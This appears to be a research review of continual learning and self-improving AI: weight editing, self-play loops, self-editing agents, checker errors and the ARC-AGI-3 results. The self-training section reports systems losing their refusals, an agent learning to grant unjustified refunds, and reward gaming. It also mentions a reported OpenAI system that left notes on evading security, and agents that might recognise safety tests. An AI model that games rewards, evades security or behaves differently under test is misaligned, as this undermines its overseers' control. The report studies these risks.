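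The results may be compatible. The programming experiment measured forgetting after training on one task, which gave such a loop less chance to build up. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on several skills in sequence, but an expert's demonstration guided the teacher each time. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-distillation works when the teacher is stable and its word-by-word guidance is reliable. A model that learned from its own sessions for six months would often have no expert to keep its teacher stable, so the warning from Wang and colleagues seems more relevant to Patel's plan than the earlier successes do.

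### Editing weights directly

In November 2026 two groups had models change weights without any training. One group, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators, gave a small model's weights to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

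Such a small change is unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes the change as a fix for a known bug, so the model probably had most of the ability already. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra could make such edits only because it had trained on records of people doing the same thing. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

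Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues then had a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. The model received its own weights, some graded answers to mathematics problems and a workspace for writing programs. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. It submitted three edits in eight sessions with this method. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4.0 percentage points, and the third made no clear difference.

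The Rio Times found no independent replication. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes find an improvement to its own weights, but continual learning would require each edit to build on the last.

### Obstacles to release

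No released frontier model appears to learn from each user by updating its weights. Google's sleep method is research, not a product. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* tested models with notes alone and kept all their weights fixed. The closest commercial attempts are narrower. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the company Engram says it trains a small set of extra weights for each team that uses its product, so that the model learns about that team's work.

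Giving each user a separate set of weights is expensive. A company saves money by processing many users' requests together, which it can do because they all use the same weights. With personal versions, the company would lose much of that saving and need more storage. A million copies of a model the size of Llama 3 70B would take up 140,000 terabytes, while a million add-ons with 0.1% as many weights would take up 140 terabytes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that the first uses of learning in the weights will be updates that many people share, or custom versions for firms that can pay for them.

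Notes are also easier than weights to move to a new model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* raises the question of what would happen to a customer's personal weights when a better model came out. The new model would probably need training on the old lessons again, but it could read the old notes immediately.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers losing earlier checks and approvals a bigger drawback of updating the weights than the computing time required. A model that has been in use for a while has test reports, security reviews and perhaps an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. The paper therefore proposes a way to update a model without changing the file that its developers released.

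An agent's notes can change what it does without changing the approved weights. An agent that writes "skip the second check, it always passes" in its notes may behave worse than the agent that inspectors approved. But an inspector can read that sentence and delete it, which is much harder to do with a lesson spread over millions of weights.

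## Whether a system can set its own tasks and judge its own results

A system can store lessons in its weights or in notes, but it also needs a source of useful lessons. Developers normally provide one by choosing the practice tasks and deciding what counts as a good result. A system that learned by itself would have to do both.

Several research teams have built systems that do part of this work in a loop with four steps:

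1. Propose a task.
2. Attempt it, usually several times.
3. Check the results.
4. Keep what worked, by training on it or saving it for later.

In AlphaZero's practice games, the rules of chess determined who had won, and an opponent of equal strength kept the games at a useful level of difficulty. Programming has similar advantages. A computer can run a short program in well under a second, at almost no cost, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

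*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses information theory to explain why a system that learns only from its own output gains no new information. A model therefore needs results from outside itself to learn anything new. Each outside pass-or-fail check adds at most one bit of information.

### Voyager and its skill library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, played Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and make tools. It used GPT-4 for most of the work and never changed the model's weights. GPT-4 received a description of the player's surroundings, health, possessions, and past successes and failures, and proposed the next task, such as making a stone shovel. It then wrote a short program for the task and corrected it using the error messages from running it in the game.

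A separate copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager saved the program in a skill library, with a description for finding it later, and new programs could build on it. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

Voyager found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. When the researchers picked its tasks at random rather than letting it choose, it found 93% fewer items, because it often attempted tasks that were still too hard. When they instead removed the component that judged its results, it found 73% fewer.

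The skill library made less difference. The researchers put Voyager in a new world with no possessions and gave it four new tasks, three times each. It completed all 12 attempts with the library and 11 without it. The library mainly saved time, cutting the rounds needed per task from about 30 to 19. GPT-4 had learned a great deal from the internet before it started playing, so it is hard to say how much of Voyager's skill came from its own exploration.

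Both the proposer and the judge made mistakes. GPT-4 sometimes set the task of getting a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and the judge could fail to treat spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a similar loop to change a model's weights. A single model writes programming puzzles and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output for a given input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

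Python, the programming language, supplies the right answers by running the programs. The software discards any program that crashes, uses risky functions or gives different outputs when run twice. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise r = 1 − s

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose the solver tries each puzzle eight times. A puzzle that it solves every time or never earns the proposer nothing, one that it solves four times earns 0.5, and one that it solves once earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for puzzles that the model almost never solves. It also rewards difficulty directly, whereas the curiosity reward for learning progress described earlier depends on measured improvement.

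The researchers trained a coding model with seven billion weights this way. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Its overall average was 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. The improvement in mathematics is more surprising because all the practice puzzles were about code. Other models trained on coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

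Larger models gained more. Coding models improved by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, gained 3.2 points from the method, compared with 4.5 from training on problems people had chosen.

The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human code and mathematics during pretraining. But the researchers gave the loop only one example program, which returned its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

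*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems built on the same idea. R-Zero trains two copies of a model, one to write problems at the edge of the other's ability and one to solve them. Agent0 extends this to tasks that require tools.

### Agents that edit their own code

A system can also use the loop to improve the harness around a model. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

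1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

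After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were practical ones, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

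Keeping weaker agents helped. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder. Progress also soon slowed when they had the original agent make every change, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving themselves.

Some of the measured gain came from luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full test. The highest scorer among many agents usually loses some of its advantage on other tasks. The SWE-bench result could be inflated for the same reason.

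Results on a test that was not used in the search are therefore more informative. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%. The changes also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The models' weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, so the improvement came from how the agent used its model.

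Getting better at coding may also make an agent better at editing itself, but getting better at writing poetry wouldn't. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed procedure to turn test results into proposals. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable by putting the part that does the task and the part that makes changes into one program, which can rewrite both.

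The new system roughly matched its predecessor's gains on Polyglot, although nobody had designed it for coding. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and it gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. The researchers then moved agents developed on paper review and robot rewards to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing improvements, and nearly all of this advantage came from the part that makes changes. This is better evidence of a general skill at improving agents than a higher coding score would be. Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

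*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a software problem.

### A robot in the laboratory

In *BioAgent*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to extend this kind of learning to physical work. Their two-armed robot follows written instructions for biology experiments, called protocols. BioAgent divides a protocol into the skills it requires and identifies which ones are missing from its library. It can build a skill from a trained movement policy, a recorded movement or commands to an instrument, and it asks a person for a demonstration when it needs one. A new skill must succeed in at least 60% of practice trials before the robot tries it in the full protocol.

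The robot started with an empty skill library. Its first protocol, which involved adding liquid to a plate and loading the plate into an incubator, required it to learn 20 skills. The second, washing a plate, required 24, of which the robot reused 17 unchanged, revised two and learned five from scratch. Accepted demonstrations fell from 180 to 54, and human time from 360 minutes to 114.

Most of that saving came from reuse, which left the robot with less to learn. The human time needed per skill fell only slightly, from about 18 minutes for each skill learned in the first protocol to about 16 minutes for each new or revised skill in the second.

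Individual skills succeeded 96.9% of the time on average, but the robot completed the first protocol in only 54% of runs and the second in 40%. Small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If each step independently succeeds 96.9% of the time, a 20-step protocol succeeds 53% of the time (0.969²⁰) and a 31-step one 38% of the time. Letting the robot retry a step or put things back in place raised the completion rates to 66% and 58%.

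No person helped during these test runs, but people did a lot of the earlier work, as they did for the other systems:

| System | What chose the tasks | What checked the results | What changed | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | GPT-4 | A separate copy of GPT-4 | A library of programs | The model, the overall goal, the prompts and the basic controls |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | The weights | The pretrained model, three types of puzzle, the prompts and the reward formulas |
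| Darwin Gödel Machine | People chose the tests; the agent chose changes to its code | Tests of coding ability | The agent's code | The models, the first agent, the tests and the search procedure |
| Hyperagents | People chose the tests; the agent chose changes to its code | Tests in several fields | The agent's code, including its method of making changes | The models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |
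| BioAgent | People chose the protocols; the agent identified missing skills | Monitoring software | The skill library and movement policies | The tools, demonstrations, corrections and a review of each protocol's requirements |

### Whether training creates an ability or brings it out

When a model's score rises after reinforcement learning, it may have gained a new ability, or it may be using an old one more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

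1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 60% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5% to 36%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model solves only six.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts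 fell.

A model might get the right number by luck, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the base model occasionally solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of these it produced valid reasoning at least once. For programming, tests of the code make lucky guesses unlikely. The researchers also found that the base model was already likely to give the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

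By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning methods they tested mostly made the model use existing ones more often.

Later work supports parts of this account. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites 2025 research that describes self-improvement as "sharpening", which pushes a model towards answers it was already likely to give. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which repeated training improved a model's first answers but made its answers less varied and worsened its performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

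*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite, that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. This could plausibly happen when a hard problem requires two ideas. Suppose the base model produces each one in 1% of attempts, independently. It will produce both in one attempt in 10,000, so even 256 attempts give it only about a 2.5% chance of solving the problem. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each idea to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem in 81% of attempts. Training would then have made a problem solvable that was practically out of reach, even though the base model could already produce both ideas.

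AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create an ability, since it began with random weights and could not play chess. The dispute is about training that starts from a language model that already has many abilities. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result. They studied fairly small models and suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might help.

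The answer also depends on what counts as a capability. If it means something a system does reliably, raising the success rate from 5% to 60% creates one. A person who asks a question once gets little benefit from a system that answers correctly in one attempt out of 128, especially if they can't tell which attempt is correct. But if the system is meant to discover things nobody taught it, producing known solutions more often isn't enough.

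The main results for Absolute Zero don't settle this, because each model got only one attempt at each problem. Larger models gained more, but that would fit either account.

### A checker that makes mistakes

In most fields no program can determine the right answer as Python does, and even a fairly good checker can then produce bad training data. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at difficult problems and 5% are right. The checker passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones:

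| | Attempts | Passed by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 47.5 |
| Wrong | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 142.5 |

Only a third of the answers it keeps are right. In general, if a share p of attempts is right, and the checker passes a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, the share of kept answers that are right is

p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

When right answers are rare, the rate at which the checker passes wrong answers (b) matters much more than the rate at which it passes right ones (a). Passing every right answer would raise the share of passed answers that are right to only about 34%, while passing 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 83%. A self-training system that proposes harder and harder tasks will keep making right answers rare, so it needs a checker that passes very few wrong ones.

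Whether the loop corrects itself depends on the kind of mistake the checker makes. If the checker passes wrong answers at random and the model learns to produce answers like the ones the checker kept, a third of the next batch will be right, up from 5%. Of the answers the checker keeps from that batch, 83% will be right, and the model will continue to improve.

But suppose the checker always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, such as a confident proof with a gap in a particular place. Two-thirds of the next batch will contain that error. The approval rate will rise from 14% to 98%, which on its own would make the training look like a great success, but only 32% of the approved answers will be right.

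A model that judges its own work is likely to make mistakes of this second kind, because whatever misled it when it wrote an answer can mislead it again when it checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* makes the related point that a model's competence limits how useful it can be as a judge. Researchers have tried training models to evaluate evaluations. They have also tried having separate groups of models check one another's work, which helps to the extent that the groups' mistakes differ.

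Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI. Yang considers verification the real gap on the way to autonomous systems and says people still choose which parts of the code an AI system should improve. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He gives self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. He also co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build it.

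### When self-play collapses

Even a perfect checker can fail to prevent training from collapsing if the system uses it only to set rewards and not to filter the training data. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) had a proposer write short programs and a solver predict what they would print. The study varied the rewards for each part and whether a filter controlled what entered the training data. Without the filter, training collapsed and didn't recover, whatever the rewards were.

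Training also collapsed when the experiment used a tiny artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. The model couldn't have learned this language in pretraining, and every program had one unambiguous answer, so the collapse didn't come from some peculiarity of Python. When the solver was still learning from an internal signal, giving the proposer access to the right answers did not make up for the solver's poor feedback and made training collapse faster.

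A proposer can also learn to earn rewards without producing useful tasks. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites research that gives this as the reason long self-play runs stop improving. Under Absolute Zero's reward formula, for example, a proposer could write programs that scramble a number thoroughly and print whether the result is odd or even. The solver can only guess, so it is right about half the time and the proposer earns about 0.5 for each puzzle. Each puzzle has a correct answer that Python can verify, but the solver learns nothing from it, just as the curious agent learns nothing from watching static on a television.

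### Domains that a system can replay

Even with a good checker, a system must be able to practise. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that many copies of an agent must be able to attempt the same task, and he calls a domain that allows this "grindable". Absolute Zero enforces a simple version of this condition by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ.

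Laboratory work only partly meets the condition. If BioAgent's robot spills half of a measured liquid, it can repeat the pouring movement, but the plate may then contain the wrong amount. Sometimes the only valid choice is to start again with a new plate.

A business or political campaign has no equivalent of a new plate. Patel asks how one would train a model to give better advice than Lyndon Johnson got in his 1948 campaign for the Senate, or to build SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. Running many real attempts in parallel wouldn't work, because a thousand rocket companies started at the same time would compete for the same customers and engineers. Waiting for more elections wouldn't help much either, because the United States elects only about 33 senators every two years. A thousand races would take around 60 years, and the voters and issues would change during that time.

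The usual reply is that AI systems could build simulators to practise in. Patel accepts this for websites and office software, and adds that rebuilding a complex application would itself be good practice for a coding model. Developers can compare these copies with the originals.

An election is much harder to simulate, because nobody knows exactly how voters would react to a message that no candidate has tried. The simulator would in effect be a checker, and an agent that practised in it a million times would tend to find plans that exploit its mistakes. Developers could correct it by comparing its predictions with real elections, but they would again be learning from a small number of slow, unrepeatable events. Patel's problem would then fall to the people or systems that build the simulator. A simulator would still be useful for parts of the job that repeat often, such as drafting a reply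 to a voter or planning a day's travel.

### What else changes during self-training

A loop that keeps any change that raises a score may damage behaviour the score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such damage in systems that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

They gave harmful requests to several models trained with Absolute Zero, and all of them behaved less safely than before training. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, its safety declined gradually. This happened even though the training puzzles contained no openly harmful material. Zhao and colleagues had also noticed that the Llama version of Absolute Zero occasionally produced worrying reasoning.

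Another system, SEAgent, learned to use a computer by practising on the kinds of task it had recently failed. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites. It seems to have lost its caution through catastrophic forgetting.

An AI system can become less safe even when its weights stay fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes in its context, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. An inspector could read the notes but might not recognize advice about repairing software as dangerous.

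An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that remembered which actions had earned good ratings. It behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds, then gave a refund to a customer who had no good reason for one. It received a high rating and soon began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This change was sudden, unlike the gradual decline during training, so an occasional safety test could easily miss it.

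The researchers tested several models on 40 invented cases of this kind, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. With the memories in context, the models often chose actions that had worked before but harmed the user or the business, while no model did so without them. This is good evidence that memories can cause the problem, but the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the results don't show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

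The workflow experiment involved a smaller change. Software searched for the best way to organise calls to a model on ordinary coding problems, and selected a workflow that produced three answers and then picked one. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

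Agents can also make themselves less secure by collecting tools that they cannot judge. In tests of tools, agents created or reused them unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of outside programs that contained hidden malicious code. The tests included no comparison with earlier versions of the agents, so they don't show that safety declined.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A direct instruction to look for danger worked better for outside programs. It raised the best model's refusal rate to 69.0%, but that model still accepted almost a third of the malicious programs.

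Later research suggests the problem extends beyond safety. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* describes a growing number of experiments in which a model's score on its main task keeps rising while other abilities decline, including how well it follows instructions and how widely it explores. Like these abilities, caution may have declined because the training did not reward it.

Notes that one version of a system leaves for the next could pass on unsafe behaviour. Schlak recounts a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an OpenAI system had left notes about how future versions could get around the company's security measures. The details remain unclear, and the report doesn't establish that any later system used the notes.

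Developers could include safety in the check that decides which changes to keep, as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests. The paper reports running its agents in isolated environments, keeping a record of every change, and finding no harmful behaviour. A developer could, for instance, reject any new version that refuses fewer dangerous requests than its parent. But the test would have to be hard to fool, because an agent selected over many rounds might learn to recognise the test questions and refuse only those.

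## How current agents learn and persist in unfamiliar settings

In 2026, AI agents went from failing almost completely to scoring nearly 100% on a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. They have done less well at ordinary computer work and robotics, where researchers have also measured much less about how agents learn.

### Games without instructions

The games make up ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Its predecessor, Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, came with worked examples, but players of ARC-AGI-3 have to find out how a game works by playing it.

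A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses an action and sees what changes. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player isn't told what the guards do or how to win. Later levels keep the rules of earlier ones and add new objects, layouts or constraints, so a player that forgets what it learned on level 2 will struggle on level 5.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test of the same name, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To do well on the test, an agent must explore a game, model how it works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The agent gathers its own data, but the game's designers choose what counts as winning.

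ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, with 183 levels between them. The organisers use another 55 "semi-private" games for official tests and keep the last 55 for a competition. Hiding these games prevents developers from writing software for the particular games in the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* shows that this is a real danger. With a harness that researchers had built by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on one they didn't.

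### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score rewards an agent for finishing levels and for needing few actions. For a game with L levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, it is the smaller of these two numbers:

Σ l / W

Σ [ l × min(1.15, (h / a)²) ] / W

Both sums run over the finished levels, 1 to k. Each level is weighted by its number, l, so later levels count for more, and W is the total weight of all L levels. The number of actions is h for the human baseline and a for the agent. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the agent's score.

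In a game with five levels, W is 15. If an agent finishes only the first three, matching the human baseline on two but needing twice as many actions on the third, it gets a quarter of the credit for the third level. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75) / 15, or 25%. Speed on one level can make up for slowness on another, and if the agent had finished all three levels in half the human number of actions, the second formula would give 46%. But as *VISTA* (2026) explains, a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%.

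ARC Prize has made the scoring more lenient since the launch. At first, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and an agent got no bonus for beating it. The baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, an agent that took 40 would have earned 25% of the credit under the old rule and 56% under the new one. Small differences between scores from before and after the change therefore mean little, although an agent that finishes no levels gets zero under either rule.

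### Scores from March to December 2026

When the benchmark launched, The Decoder reported a top score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize later revised its figures, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) lists Opus 4.6 as the launch leader, with 0.50%. Scores rose slowly at first. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, followed by 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

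In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November, lists several later models above 97%.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% | – |
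| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for Argon and Fable 5.2 are less certain than the rest because they come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, but it can't be the standard one if Faisal's figure is right.

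Smaller models still lag behind larger ones on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the original grid puzzles and 81.7% on their harder successor, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. These models are evidently much better at inferring a rule from worked examples than at collecting the evidence themselves.

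### What the surrounding software contributes

The harnesses differ in what they let a model remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations (which OpenAI calls "compaction") so the model can keep using earlier work.

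OpenAI had found in July that the test harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was surprised that the model, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on the games. The official test's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score from 7.8% to 38.3%.

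Two OpenAI models were tested with both a standard harness and one with fuller memory, which allows a rough comparison of how much the model and the harness software contributed. Switching to the fuller-memory harness added 30.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 54.9 points with the standard harness and 61.6 with the fuller-memory one. The four tests aren't perfectly matched, because OpenAI ran one of them itself, but the model and the harness both clearly mattered, and the model mattered more.

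Neither harness contains strategies for the games, so the model still has to discover the rules. The harness determines how much of what it learns the model can use on the next move. Under the standard conditions, a person would have to forget everything after each move except what they had written on a card. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had just been thinking, so in this respect the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with them.

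The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms. It also tests whether a model can choose what to write down, which matters for the dispute about notes and fixed weights. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording positions, rules and planned sequences of moves in a few symbols, but its notes still left out much of what it needed. Fable 5.2 lost 16.5 points under the same restriction and Gemini 4 Argon lost 47.7, so the ability to keep good notes seems to vary a lot between models.

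The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. At "none" in the standard harness, it scored 35.2%. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a usable history of the game. The article's title overstates the harness's role, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol got similar help and scored far less.

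Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization. This doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which manages memory. Chollet sensibly rules out harnesses that developers build for the test or fill with knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings open to every customer if the company reports the settings and the cost.

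Software written for the games can take over much more of the task from the model. In the 2026 competition, the team Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs without an internet connection. Earlier in the year, the team had won an interim prize from ARC Prize for a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The software turns the grid into variables, and the model tests its ideas about the game as a programmer would test a program. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind in a field of 4,923 teams, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. These scores are far above the 2% to 6% that small released models got on official tests, although the competition used different games. The teams' own engineering must account for much of the difference.

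### How unfamiliar the games were

Every official game was new to the models, but ARC Prize had released 25 examples of the same type in March, so companies could have trained later models on thousands of similar games. Chollet's objection that skill can come from large amounts of training data would then apply to a high score.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of a particular kind, but the Witness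 results can't show what Anthropic trained on. They also concern Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra's gains may have been broader.

Earlier failures show what the games demanded. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers collected the models' recorded reasoning on the public games, wrote a correct strategy for each game, and had coding agents look for where the models went wrong. ddxgz, a blogger who summarised the findings, describes two common mistakes. Sometimes a model noticed an action's effect in one place but inferred the wrong general rule. At other times it treated the game as one it knew from its training data, so it could play competently towards the wrong goal.

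The games are also much more orderly than most real situations, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize therefore doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, but its president, Greg Kamradt, called the model "a meaningful step change" in how efficiently AI learns new environments. That seems fair within these limits.

### Practice compared with people

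ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for experience or skill at puzzles. Each person attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players.

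Chollet and his colleagues found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected models to need many more actions even after becoming able to finish the games. The result is surprising if AI systems always need far more practice than people.

The comparison covers only experience gained during the game. It leaves out most of what Chollet calls priors, which for a model might include practice on similar games. Patel's estimate that models learn about a millionth as much as people from each example concerns their earlier training, so both findings could be true of the same model.

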